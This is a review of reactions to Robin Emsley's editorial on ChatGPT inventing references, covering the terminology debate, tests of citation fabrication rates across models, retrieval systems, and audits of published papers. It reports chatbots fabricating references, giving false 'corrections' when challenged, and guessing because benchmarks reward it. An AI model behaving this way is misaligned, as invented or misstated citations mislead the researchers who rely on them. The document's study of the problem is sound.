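# Reception of Robin Emsley's warning about fabricated references from chatbots

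## Emsley's 2023 editorial and how other writers used it

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is a chatbot built on such a model. Researchers soon began asking it for scientific literature, and some received references to papers that did not exist, with plausible authors, reputable journals and sensible titles.

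In August 2023, Robin Emsley, the editor of the journal *Schizophrenia*, published a short editorial titled "ChatGPT: these are not hallucinations – they're fabrications and falsifications" (Emsley, 2023). He described how ChatGPT had given him fabricated references and warned that invented material would get into the scientific literature. As the title indicates, he objected to calling such errors "hallucinations", the usual term.

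Several kinds of bad reference are easy to confuse. A fabricated reference is one to a work that does not exist, regardless of who or what produced it and with what intent. A citation error is a wrong detail, such as a year or page number, in a reference to a real work. An unsupported citation points to a real work that does not support the claim it is cited for. Hallucination is the usual name for any false output from an LLM, including false references. Psychiatrists use the same word for a perception without an external stimulus, such as hearing a voice when nobody is speaking. They use confabulation for a false memory that fills a gap without intent to deceive, and some writers prefer that word for LLM errors.

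Two more terms matter for testing the warning. Retrieval means having a model search a database or the web and answer from what it finds, instead of relying on its training alone. An audit is a systematic check of the references in published or posted papers. It is the most direct way to learn how many invented references authors, reviewers and editors missed.

### The thalamus test

Emsley was planning a study using an existing set of structural MRI scans that showed brain changes associated with antipsychotic treatment. He registered with OpenAI, described the data and asked for advice on method. He found the suggestions about research questions, hypotheses and outcomes mostly sensible and rather mundane. He got generalities about the statistics and a recommendation to consult a statistician.

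The trouble began when Emsley asked ChatGPT which brain regions would be of particular interest. Its answer included the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays sensory signals. This surprised him, so he asked for supporting literature. ChatGPT supplied five references, some to work by established researchers in reputable journals. Emsley was excited at first because this looked like a body of work he had missed.

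He then looked for the papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. The first reference led to a well-known study of brain changes over time, but that study did not focus on the thalamus. He could trace only one of the other four, and he says nothing more about it. He searched for the remaining three by author, title and journal and found nothing, either there or in Google Scholar. The references came with DOIs (Digital Object Identifiers), permanent codes that should each lead to one particular publication, but these led to unrelated papers. On his account, the list held three fabricated references and one unsupported citation. The DOIs strengthen the case a good deal, because a search can miss an obscure paper, but a real paper should not also carry a code that belongs to something else.

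Emsley then asked ChatGPT about studies whose content he knew, including his own, and some of the answers were plainly wrong. He also told it to check one of the bad references. It apologized and gave a "correct" reference, which was also wrong, as was the next one.

Finally, he asked for a 2,000-word editorial on using ChatGPT in research, with up to six references. He had to ask repeatedly to get the references cited in the text and the list completed. He found that the first reference was inappropriate and the fifth was fictitious. He published the thalamus references and the generated editorial as supplements, so anyone can repeat his checks.

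Nobody can repeat Emsley's conversation, because he names no model version and does not date his sessions. Walters and Wilder (2023) point out in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* that OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023 and reported that it gave fewer false answers than earlier versions. Emsley may have used GPT-4 or the older GPT-3.5. His test shows that a popular chatbot could fabricate references in 2023 when a careful user asked an ordinary question. It does not provide a usable rate of fabrication, and it cannot serve as a baseline for judging later models.

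### Five separate claims

The editorial runs to little more than a page of argument, and it packs in claims that need quite different evidence:

- **Chatbots invent references.** Emsley has his own test for this, and he adds figures from three earlier studies of references that ChatGPT produced.
- **They misstate real papers.** He thought this went beyond the false references, which had drawn most of the attention because they are the easiest errors to detect. But he gives no examples of the wrong answers, so a reader has to take his word for them.
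- **"Hallucination" is the wrong word.** Hallucinations are false perceptions, he writes, and he had met with something else.
- **Fictitious material threatens the scientific literature.** He calls this a more immediate threat than the human extinction that dominated talk of AI regulation at the time. This is a forecast. He points to no published paper that contains an invented reference.
- **Prohibition in research deserved a hearing.** Emsley asks how people could use so defective a tool without "public outcry and calls for prohibition". His closing advice is milder: use ChatGPT at your own peril, and not as an aid to scientific writing.

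Emsley's forecast does not follow from his claim about invented references. Even if a chatbot invented half its references, the literature would not be harmed if authors looked them up. Emsley expects harm because the inventions are believable enough to fool established scientists, and because ChatGPT tends to "double down" when a user challenges it. Both make checking less likely or less effective, but we can't infer from either how often authors skip it.

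Emsley takes his preferred terms, "fabrication" and "falsification", from the Office of Research Integrity, the part of the US Department of Health and Human Services that deals with research misconduct. In his paraphrase, fabrication is making up data or results, and falsification is manipulating, changing or omitting data so that the research is not accurately represented. These definitions fit chatbot errors only loosely. An invented reference is made up, but it is neither data nor a result. A false summary of a real paper misrepresents somebody else's research, while the definition of falsification is about a researcher's own.

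Emsley then writes that if one assumes "the absence of malicious intent", confabulation would be a better description, as others had already proposed. This is a large concession for an editorial with this title. Nothing in the editorial suggests that he seriously believed ChatGPT meant to deceive him, but he compares the chatbot to a colleague with pseudologia fantastica, or pathological lying, and sees "a decided reluctance to perform the task" in its incomplete reference list.

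### What later writers cite him for

Four works that cite the editorial use it for its vocabulary, its account of how the errors arise, or its warning about publishing. None cites it for the thalamus test. Four works are too few to establish which use is most common, but they show that writers can cite Emsley for points far removed from what he found.

In *Hallucinating with AI*, the philosopher Osler (2025) discusses how people can come to hallucinate *with* a chatbot, for instance when it affirms and elaborates a user's delusions. Osler also reviews objections to the term "hallucination" and credits Emsley with the argument that hallucinations are false perceptions and models perceive nothing, so the word misrepresents how they work. Of this argument, Emsley wrote only that hallucinations are false perceptions. The rest is a fair completion of his thought, but he never discusses what a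 model can or cannot perceive.

Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, also cite him for terminology. They searched fourteen databases for definitions of "AI hallucination", up to the start of October 2023, and found 333 among 3,753 records, with no consistent meaning. They list Emsley's "falsification and fabrication" among the alternative terms and remark that he provided no definition. This is a little unfair, since he gave the research-integrity definitions, although he never adapted them to chatbots. Elsewhere they cite him alongside two other critics for the concern that "hallucination" is inappropriate and potentially harmful. Emsley edits a journal about schizophrenia, an illness in which hallucinations are a central symptom, but he objects only that the word is inaccurate and too charitable, not that it is harmful.

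*Beyond Discrimination* (Tortora, 2024), a review of generative AI in forensic psychiatry, cites Emsley for an explanation of how LLMs produce false information. According to this explanation, LLMs produce probable text from estimates of semantic similarity, and when something disrupts this process, false information gets mixed in with true. Emsley took this from McGowan and colleagues, one of the earlier studies he relied on, so his editorial is a second-hand source for it. Tortora also cites McGowan and colleagues directly, two sentences earlier, for the fact that ChatGPT makes up references.

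Talk of a disruption also implies a doubtful mechanism, in which the model normally tracks the truth and occasionally breaks down. Pantsar and Fabry (2024) argue in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* that a model learns which pieces of text tend to follow which, and a chatbot uses those patterns to answer. Mistakes are bound to happen where some content fits poorly with the general patterns. They think hardware faults and software bugs are unlikely causes. On their account, the same process produces both invented and correct references.

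*Navigating the light and shadow of scientific publishing* (Palmisani, Segelcke and Vollert, 2024), an article on pain research, repeats the warning about publishing. It cites Emsley for the spread of false information on the internet, the danger that chatbots will "turbocharge" the output of paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers), and the tendency of AI to write true-sounding but fabricated text. Only the last of these is in the editorial, which doesn't mention paper mills or the internet at large. Emsley did write of "masses of fictitious material" entering the literature, so a generous reader could say that he supports the point about a large volume of fabricated material, though not the point about paper mills. A stricter reader would call the citation unsupported.

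Palmisani and colleagues also disagree with Emsley on policy. They draw on his account of the risk but do not think it justifies a ban. They consider an AI-free workplace unattainable or unenforceable, and they argue that some of the journal policies then in force or under discussion would not last, because generated text was improving too fast for anyone to detect it. They add that a ban would take a useful tool from researchers, especially the many whose first language is not English.

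### Hallucination, confabulation, bullshit or fabrication

Emsley was probably not the first psychiatrist to object in print to the word "hallucination". Søren Østergaard, of Aarhus University's Department of Clinical Medicine, and Kristoffer Nielbo, who directs the university's Center for Humanities Computing, also objected to it in a 2023 article in the rival journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. They call GPT-4 "recently launched", which suggests, but does not prove, that they wrote in the spring, before Emsley's August editorial. None of Emsley's six references is to their work.

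The Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin* summarizes Østergaard and Nielbo's objection to the term "hallucination" as imprecise and potentially stigmatizing. Maleki and colleagues explain the reasoning. A hallucination is a percept with no stimulus behind it, whereas a model has no senses and its errors come from its data and prompts. The stigma comes from tying a software fault to a symptom of mental illness, particularly schizophrenia. Østergaard and Nielbo wanted more specific labels, such as "non sequitur" or "hasty generalization", and asked GPT-3.5 for suggestions. Such labels could help with some errors of reasoning, but they do little for fabricated references, because a nonexistent paper with another paper's DOI is hard to describe as a conclusion drawn too fast from too little data.

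The term "confabulation" has the most support among clinicians. Smith, Greaves and Panch took up the comparison in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* in November 2023, about ten weeks after Emsley. They suggest that in people, weak monitoring by the right half of the brain may let the left half produce fluent stories that ignore their context. LLMs likewise produce fluent text without any outside check. Later writers who prefer the term tend to take it from this paper. In *A guide to prompt design*, Maaz, Palaganas and colleagues (2025) call it the more accurate term, citing Smith and colleagues but not Emsley.

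De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) don't either. Their paper, *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, makes the fullest clinical case for the term "confabulation". People with dementia or Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, may fill a gap in memory with a coherent story that they believe to be true. An LLM with too little information also fills the gap with something plausible. De Boer and colleagues limit the comparison to this outward behaviour, since an LLM has no memory of events and no awareness that could fail. They don't count it as confabulation when a model repeats a falsehood from its training data, because the model is then misinformed. They would keep "hallucination" for speech-recognition software such as OpenAI's Whisper, which takes in sound and sometimes writes down words that nobody spoke.

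This describes Emsley's experience rather well, since he asked for studies on a narrow topic and got something that looked like an answer. But "confabulation" is also a symptom that patients have, so anyone who rejects "hallucination" because of stigma should hesitate over it too. Maleki and colleagues point out that the same problem resurfaces with the new term.

Some philosophers and other critics prefer the term "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used for talk by someone who does not care whether it is true. According to Osler, who lists Hicks and colleagues (2024) among these critics, they argue that indifference describes text generators better than misperception does, because the generators produce probable strings of words without assessing whether they are true. The argument has some force for references, since a correct citation and an invented one can look identical.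 Osler also reports a reply from Gunkel and Coghlan (2025), who argue that many advocates of "bullshit" object to describing machines in human terms but do so themselves, since only someone capable of caring about the truth can fail to care about it. Gunkel and Coghlan do not object to metaphor itself, and find "hallucination" and "confabulation" more apt.

Pantsar and Fabry argue that "hallucinating", "confabulating" and "bullshitting" all fail to improve anyone's understanding of chatbot errors, and they would drop all three words. On the theory they use, a metaphor applies our understanding of one thing to another. It can fail because the two things are too different, because no workable mapping connects them, or because the first is itself unclear. They also ask what we would lose by giving up mental metaphors for chatbot errors entirely, and they settle for the word "mistakes".

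"Fabrication" is not on their list. The standard objection to the word, which Emsley half-conceded, is that people who fabricate usually mean to. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) use it without that implication in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*. They define fabrication as the creation of sources, data, documents or testimonies that do not exist, and state that such output does not imply human-like deceptive intent in the model. If a person knowingly presents the invented item as genuine, that is intentional and may count as disinformation. Their definition names sources explicitly, so it covers invented references, whereas Emsley's research-integrity definition has to be stretched to include them. It would not cover his complaint about false summaries of real papers. Baydili and colleagues would class those as hallucinations, a term they apply to output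 that conflicts with the sources it cites.

To a research-integrity officer, "fabrication" is a charge against somebody however it is defined, and part of the force of Emsley's title comes from that. The word is still practical for references, because a librarian can check in a few minutes whether a cited paper exists. "Hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit" all describe how an error came about, so choosing between them requires a theory of what happens inside the model. Maleki and colleagues, who count "fabrication" among their three viable replacements, found it in several 2023 works besides Emsley's. Walters and Wilder use both "fabrication" and "hallucination", and call fabricated citations one type of hallucination.

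## Tests that ask chatbots for references

Anyone with access to the right databases can check whether a paper exists, and within months of ChatGPT's release researchers began checking the references that chatbots gave. They usually write a prompt that asks for references, or for a short paper with a reference list, and submit it many times with different topics. They then search PubMed, Google Scholar and similar databases for each reference and count the ones they cannot find. The fabrication rate is that count divided by the total number of references.

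The fabrication rate depends on how researchers distinguish a fabricated reference from a citation error. If a chatbot gives the right authors and nearly the right title but the wrong journal, Walters and Wilder count the paper as real and record an error. A stricter team could call it fabricated. The topics and the wording of the prompt also affect the rate, so rates from different tests are hard to compare.

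These tests also examine only the chatbot's output, so they cannot show how many users look the references up or how many fabricated references are published. Counting those requires an audit of published papers.

### The tests of 2023

Emsley cited three small early tests. Athaluri, Manthena and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Reality*, had ChatGPT write 50 research proposals and checked their 178 references. They could not trace 28 (16%). Another 41 cited real papers but gave a DOI that did not exist or belonged to something else.

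In *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* (2023), Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues got much worse results from 30 short medical papers written by GPT-3.5. The chatbot made up 47% of the 115 references, got details wrong in another 46%, and got only 7% entirely right. The prompt asked for the PubMed number of each cited paper, and more than 90% of those numbers were wrong. More references would probably have counted as correct without that requirement.

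McGowan and colleagues found two correct references among 35. Another 12 resembled real papers but had errors such as the wrong authors, journal or year, and the other 21 were mixtures of several papers. Walters and Wilder would probably have counted some of those 12 as real papers with citation errors.

Walters and Wilder pooled six early studies, including Athaluri's and Bhattacharyya's but not McGowan's, and calculated that ChatGPT had fabricated 51% of 732 references. That average is not very informative, because the studies' rates range from 17% to 94% and nearly half the references come from one radiology study with a rate of 64%.

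Their own test is more useful, because it compares two models on the same task. In the first week of April 2023, they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write a literature review on each of 42 topics, with at least five scholarly sources. The resulting 84 papers contained 636 references. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Among the real ones, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had at least one substantive error, such as a wrong year or page number. Their article appeared 19 days after Emsley's editorial, but it is independent evidence rather than a reply, because it uses text generated in April and does not cite him.

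A reader could have used about 26% of GPT-3.5's references as they stood, because 45% were real and 57% of those had no errors. For GPT-4 the share was about 62%, because 82% were real and 76% of those had no errors.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| References | 222 | 414 |
| Fabricated | 55% | 18% |
| Real, with a substantive error | about 20% | about 20% |
| Real, without one | about 26% | about 62% |
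| Fabricated references per paper | 2.9 | 1.8 |

GPT-4 invented fewer references and made errors in a smaller share of the real ones. The 20% in the table is the same for both models only because a much larger share of GPT-4's references was real. If GPT-4 had still made errors in 43% of its real references, about 47% of all its references would have been usable instead of 62%. But GPT-4 also gave nearly twice as many references per paper, and an average paper still contained nearly two that did not exist.

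The topics were fairly easy, similar to those American universities set for first-year students, and included the original purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy. Emsley's question about the thalamus was much narrower. GPT-4 also cost $20 a month at the time, so users of the free version got the worse model.

### Why models invent references

An LLM produces likely text, and references follow rigid patterns, so a model that has learned which surnames, title words and journals go together in a field can write a convincing reference to a paper that doesn't exist. Walters and Wilder doubt that this is the full explanation. If ChatGPT relied on prediction alone, they argue, one might expect all its references to be wrong. They suspect that it sometimes recognizes a reference and copies it exactly, and invents one when it doesn't.

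But prediction can also reproduce a real reference exactly. If a reference appears thousands of times in a model's training data, its exact wording is also the most likely wording. This fits the results in *GhostCite*, where Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked 13 models for computer science references. The real references recurred from run to run far more than the invented ones did. The most frequent were famous papers, such as the one that introduced U-Net, a method for analysing medical images.

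Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a more general account, which does not depend on a model predicting one word at a time. They compare producing true statements with the easier task of recognizing them. Take a mixture of half true statements and half plausible falsehoods, and use the model to sort them: a statement counts as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that

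error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of true statements, and δ, which they expect to be small after the first stage of training, measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. In words, a model that cannot tell true statements of some kind from false ones will also produce false ones. For references, |V|/|E| is tiny because plausible titles vastly outnumber papers.

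Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. For these, Kalai and colleagues expect the error rate after the first stage of training to be at least the share of facts that appeared exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appeared once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. The result goes back to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which opens with nonexistent article titles as its example of the problem.

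This argument works better for obscure papers than for famous ones. A paper that thousands of others cite appears thousands of times in the training text, so the rule about facts seen once gives no reason to expect errors about it. Test results mostly follow this pattern. For *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025), Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o for literature on three mental disorders. GPT-4o fabricated 6% of the references on major depression, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, which have smaller literatures. Most of the DOIs on the fabricated references led to unrelated papers, as they had for Emsley.

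The date of a paper also matters. In the test by Xu and colleagues, 28% of the references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. Part of the reason must be that many papers from 2025 came out after the models' training data ended.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage it. Most of them give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero. Developers who tune their models to do well on such benchmarks get models that guess. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalizing uncertainty.

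Tests that ask for references often encourage models to invent them. Xu and colleagues told the models to supply an exact number of references and forbade empty lists and apologies. A model that could name only six suitable papers when told to give ten had to make up the rest or disobey. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) also put questions to ten models without requesting references, and their 3,030 answers contained no formal references. So models invent references when someone asks for them, which is also when the inventions do harm.

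### Newer models without search

The newest model in any of these tests is GPT-5.3. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, compared it with DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 in March 2026. They chose ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with serious brain conditions, and asked each model for ten references per topic, 300 in all. They used the paid web versions with search switched off. The prompt asked for papers from 2020 or later and told the models not to make anything up. Two specialists checked the references without knowing which model had produced them.

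Some kind of error appeared in 55% of the references, including the 28.3% of all references that were fabricated outright. DeepSeek-V3 did best, with errors in 23% of its references and fabrications in 8%. GPT-5.3 had errors in 69% and fabrications in 27%, while Grok-4 had errors in 73% and fabrications in 50%.

GPT-5.3's rate of 27% is higher than the 18% that Walters and Wilder found for GPT-4 three years earlier. But the newer test used far more specialized topics and required recent papers, which the models handle badly, so the higher rate does not mean that OpenAI's models got worse. Still, a current model in early 2026 could fail in the way Emsley described, even after a warning not to. The differences between topics are less certain because there were only ten references per model and topic.

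Larger tests do not show a steady decline either. Naser collected 69,557 references in four fields from ten models without retrieval. The share that could not be confirmed ranged from 11.4% to 56.8%, depending on the model. It fell from 45% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to 11% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 49% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to 57% for Haiku 4.5. GPT-5-mini gave fewer than half as many references as GPT-4o-mini for the same prompts, so some of its improvement may come from naming only papers it was likely to get right.

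Naser's software did the matching, and it was somewhat too strict. A second check of a sample of 75 references it had classed as fabricated found that eight were real.

Xu and colleagues report a still wider range, from 14% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan, with GPT-5 at 51%. Two models appear in both their test and Naser's. DeepSeek-V3.1 has a rate of 14% in Xu's test and 29% in Naser's, while Llama 4 Maverick has 46% in Xu's and 34% in Naser's. Since the same model can do twice as badly with a different prompt and set of topics, these rates can't be assumed to hold for later models.

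*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, a July 2026 test on orthopaedic guidelines, had a more encouraging result, with ChatGPT-5 fabricating 7% of 2,736 references. ChatGPT can search the web, so this figure may not measure the model's memory. Only 49% of the references were correct in every detail, and only 28 of 350 answers had a faultless list. A user would rarely get many invented references in one list, but would still have to check every entry.

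Asking a chatbot to check references doesn't help much. Xu and colleagues gave their 13 models 100 references, half of them valid, and asked whether each was valid. The models were right 38% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from guessing. ChatGPT's corrections didn't help Emsley much either.

### What retrieval changes

With retrieval, the model no longer has to remember the literature. Systems differ in detail, but the process usually goes like this:

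1. The software turns the user's question into one or more search queries.
2. It runs them against the web or a database of papers. Many systems compare meanings as well as words, by converting the query and each passage into lists of numbers and looking for close matches.
3. A slower model may then read the query together with each promising passage and put the best ones first.
4. The software adds these passages to the prompt, and the LLM writes an answer that indicates which passage supports which statement.
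5. The software or the LLM compiles the reference list.

Starting each reference from a record of an existing work should greatly reduce fabrication. It should do less about unsupported citations, Emsley's second complaint, because the LLM can still misstate what a real paper shows or cite it for the wrong statement, even with access to the paper.

In *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, an early comparison, Aljamaan, Temsah and colleagues (2024) scored references from 0 for no errors to 11 for errors in every item checked. ChatGPT 3.5 had a median score of 11. Elicit and SciSpace, which search academic papers, had a median of 1 and gave no false titles in 100 references each. Yet 58 of Elicit's references and 60 of SciSpace's failed the relevance test, which required the prompt's keywords to appear in the paper's title, abstract or keywords. That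 test is crude, since a relevant paper may use other words, but it suggests that a real reference may still be of little use. Bing and Perplexity scored 11 and 7 although they could search the web, so access to search did not by itself prevent errors.

OpenScholar, a system that Asai and colleagues described in *Nature* in February 2026, provides stronger evidence. It searches 45 million open-access papers and cites them as accurately as human experts do, according to *OpenScholar*, a summary by UW-Madison Data Science. GPT-4o invented 78–90% of its citations. This comparison may somewhat overstate the benefit of retrieval, because GPT-4o fabricated only 20% in the mental health test by Linardon and colleagues. The OpenScholar researchers warn that such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature, according to Nature Asia (2026).

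Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the links in answers from ten commercial systems with web search. They counted a link as invented if it did not open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. Between 3% and 13% of links met this definition. This is not exactly a rate of fabricated references, because the archive misses some real pages and a paper can exist even if the link to it is wrong.

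Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro "deep research" agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report, had the highest rate, inventing 13.3% of its links. OpenAI's deep research agent invented 3.5%. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may be restricted to pages it has visited, but they could not inspect either system to check. They also tested newer models, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that 4% to 9% of links did not open, including links to pages that had once existed.

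*Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) argues that a model connected to a database may still make up or corrupt details of a reference while it processes the search results. Letting ordinary software copy the reference from the database record would be safer.

Checking links automatically also works. When Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a tool for this, the share of its links that did not open fell from 16% to 0.6%. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged.

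Xu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from turning search on, and GPT-5's rate of invalid references rose from 43% to 59%. This seems to contradict the findings above, but it is weak evidence against retrieval because they turned on step-by-step reasoning at the same time and controlled both through a third-party service, which may not have provided the developers' full search tools.

Citations that don't support the statements they accompany have been harder to eliminate. The preprint *OpenScholar* (2024) reports that when models without retrieval did cite real papers, the abstracts mostly did not support the statements. Some of those statements may have had support elsewhere in the paper, but an abstract usually contains the main findings. Retrieval helped, though other systems with retrieval have still left many statements unsupported. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*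 mentions an older benchmark on which even the best systems fully supported only about half their answers.

SourceCheckup, a study by Wu and colleagues, had similar results in medicine. Docslounge's newsletter article *How Accurate Are Large Language Models at Citing Medical Literature?* reports that they examined more than 1,000 clinical questions and answers and found that even leading models properly supported only about half their medical claims. This second-hand account does not separate models with search from those without.

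A link checker cannot find such errors, because the paper exists and the link works. Somebody has to read the paper and compare it with the claim. Emsley caught such errors because he already knew the studies.

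## Invented references found in published papers

Audits of published papers can test Emsley's forecast, at least for references to works that do not exist.

### How an audit works

The auditors first extract the reference lists, from structured files where these exist and otherwise from PDFs. Software splits each reference into parts such as title, authors and journal, and searches for it in large databases such as Crossref and OpenAlex. This first search finds most references. Most of the rest are real too, such as theses, web pages, articles in obscure journals, or references whose titles the software garbled. So the auditors filter out non-academic items, search again in Google Scholar, and have people look up some or all of the references still missing.

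Checking flagged references by hand is slow. Xu and colleagues also audited 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. Their software flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references, and 16 people spent about a month checking the flagged ones. They judged only 739 invalid, so about 70% of the flags were false alarms.

### The Lancet audit

In May 2026 *The Lancet* published an audit by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues. It covered 2,471,758 papers dated from January 2023 to 18 February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. The papers contained 125.6 million references. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), the team checked the 97.1 million with a PubMed identifier and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

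In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Reports of the audit also give a rate of 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers for early 2026, a measure explained in Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. One affected paper in 277 is about 36 in 10,000, so each affected paper contained about 1.6 fabricated references on average. In 2023, about 3.5 papers in 10,000 were affected, with about four fabricated references among them. The share of affected papers therefore rose about tenfold, while the number of fabricated references per paper published rose more than twelvefold.

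The papers had 39 checked references each on average, so 10,000 papers have roughly 393,000. The rate of 56.9 fabrications per 10,000 papers is therefore about 0.014% of references, or one in 6,900. Over the whole period, the share was one in 24,000.

In an interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz says the system is 91% accurate. The team's validation measured how many flagged references were fabricated, but not how many fabricated ones the system missed. If the 91% refers to the flagged references, about 360 of the 4,046 were false alarms, which is far too few to explain the growth.

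Most affected papers (91%) had one or two fabricated references, but The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes a urology paper in which 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated. Review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, against 10.6 for other types. Topaz's explanation is that reviews have longer reference lists and that researchers use AI most often to summarize literature. Longer lists could account for much of the gap, since the rate is per paper. Fabricated references in reviews could also do more damage, because clinical guidelines draw on reviews.

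At the time of the audit, publishers had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers. Many of these papers were only months old, and the publishers may not have known about the problem.

### Why another estimate is far larger

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimate that four collections of papers gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025, 36 times the Lancet total for more than three years. They examined 111 million references from PubMed Central and the preprint servers arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities), which post papers before peer review.

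Zhao and colleagues estimate the share of references that are hallucinated, without deciding whether any particular one is fabricated. They measure the share of references whose titles they cannot match, subtract the share from before chatbots as their method's normal failure rate, and attribute the excess to hallucination. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Their data end there, so the annual total assumes that the trends continued to December.

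The wider range of subjects explains only a small part of the difference from the Lancet audit. Nearly two thirds of the hallucinated citations that Zhao and colleagues estimate for August 2025 are in PubMed Central. Their rate for that archive, 0.27%, is about 20 times the Lancet audit's rate for late 2025, which works out at about 0.013% of checked references.

The main reason is probably that the Lancet team checked only references with a PubMed identifier. An invented paper has no PubMed record, so a reference to it can carry an identifier only by mistake. The team did not check 28.5 million references without identifiers, and invented ones are probably much more common among them. The team also had to judge references one by one and filtered out doubtful cases, whereas Zhao and colleagues count the whole excess.

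That excess could include anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022, such as more citations of obscure new journals. Zhao and colleagues still call their estimate conservative, because they tolerate misspellings and count only titles that don't seem to exist. The Lancet figure is a minimum for biomedicine, apart from its false positives, while the larger total could be too high or too low. A *Nature* analysis from April 2026 is closer to the larger total. It estimated that tens of thousands of 2025 publications might contain invalid AI-generated references, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

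### Which fields and authors are most affected

Zhao and colleagues found markedly higher rates of hallucinated references in the social sciences and computer science than in other fields. They estimated that about one reference in 52 on SSRN was hallucinated.

Small teams and single authors have higher rates of hallucinated citations than large teams. Zhao and colleagues also compared last authors, who in many fields are the most senior. Before 2023, those on papers with hallucinated citations had published 27% to 73% fewer papers than those on comparable papers, depending on the collection, but by 2025 they were publishing about as much. On SSRN, 51% of the last authors on papers with hallucinated citations had published nothing before 2023. Newcomers know less of the literature, so they are less likely to notice that a cited paper doesn't exist, and a single author has no colleagues to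 notice it.

Real people named in hallucinated citations tend to be prominent, with 69% more publications than the authors in comparable genuine references. Some of Emsley's thalamus references also named prominent people.

Peer review removes few of these references, which is the failure of checking that Emsley's forecast required. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and estimate that 85% of the hallucinated references remained. Rates were clearly lower only in the top tenth of journals by impact.

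### Audits of single fields

Audits of single fields are small enough for people to check suspicious references. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three major computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. Their software flagged references in 2,950 papers, and manual checks confirmed at least one hallucinated reference in 295 of them. The number of affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28%) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%). The researchers stopped checking each paper after the first confirmed case, so they have no total for hallucinated references.

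In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) narrowed 113,588 references from computing education papers published since 2021 down to 464 candidates. They confirmed 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers, all from 2025 and early 2026. At the field's main conference, the number of hallucinated references rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

Only 13 of the 30 appeared to be wholly invented. The other 17 had a real title but false details, and in every case at least some of the author names were wrong. One gave the correct title, conference and DOI of a real paper but credited it to three well-known researchers who had not written it. Because that paper exists, this is strictly a citation error, though not an ordinary slip. Sakai and colleagues also count a reference as hallucinated if it resembles a real paper but gets at least two key details wrong. Both audits would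 report fewer cases if they counted only references to works that don't exist.

### False alarms and missed cases

A flawed audit can greatly overstate how many references are invented. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers about LLMs could not be traced. In November, in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) withdrew that figure and replaced it with 0.14%, or 13 of 9,012 references. The first audit had extracted the references from PDFs. Its software joined DOIs to the text that followed, treated fragments of tables as references, and extracted nothing from 16 papers. None of the 939 references it flagged was among the 13 fabrications.

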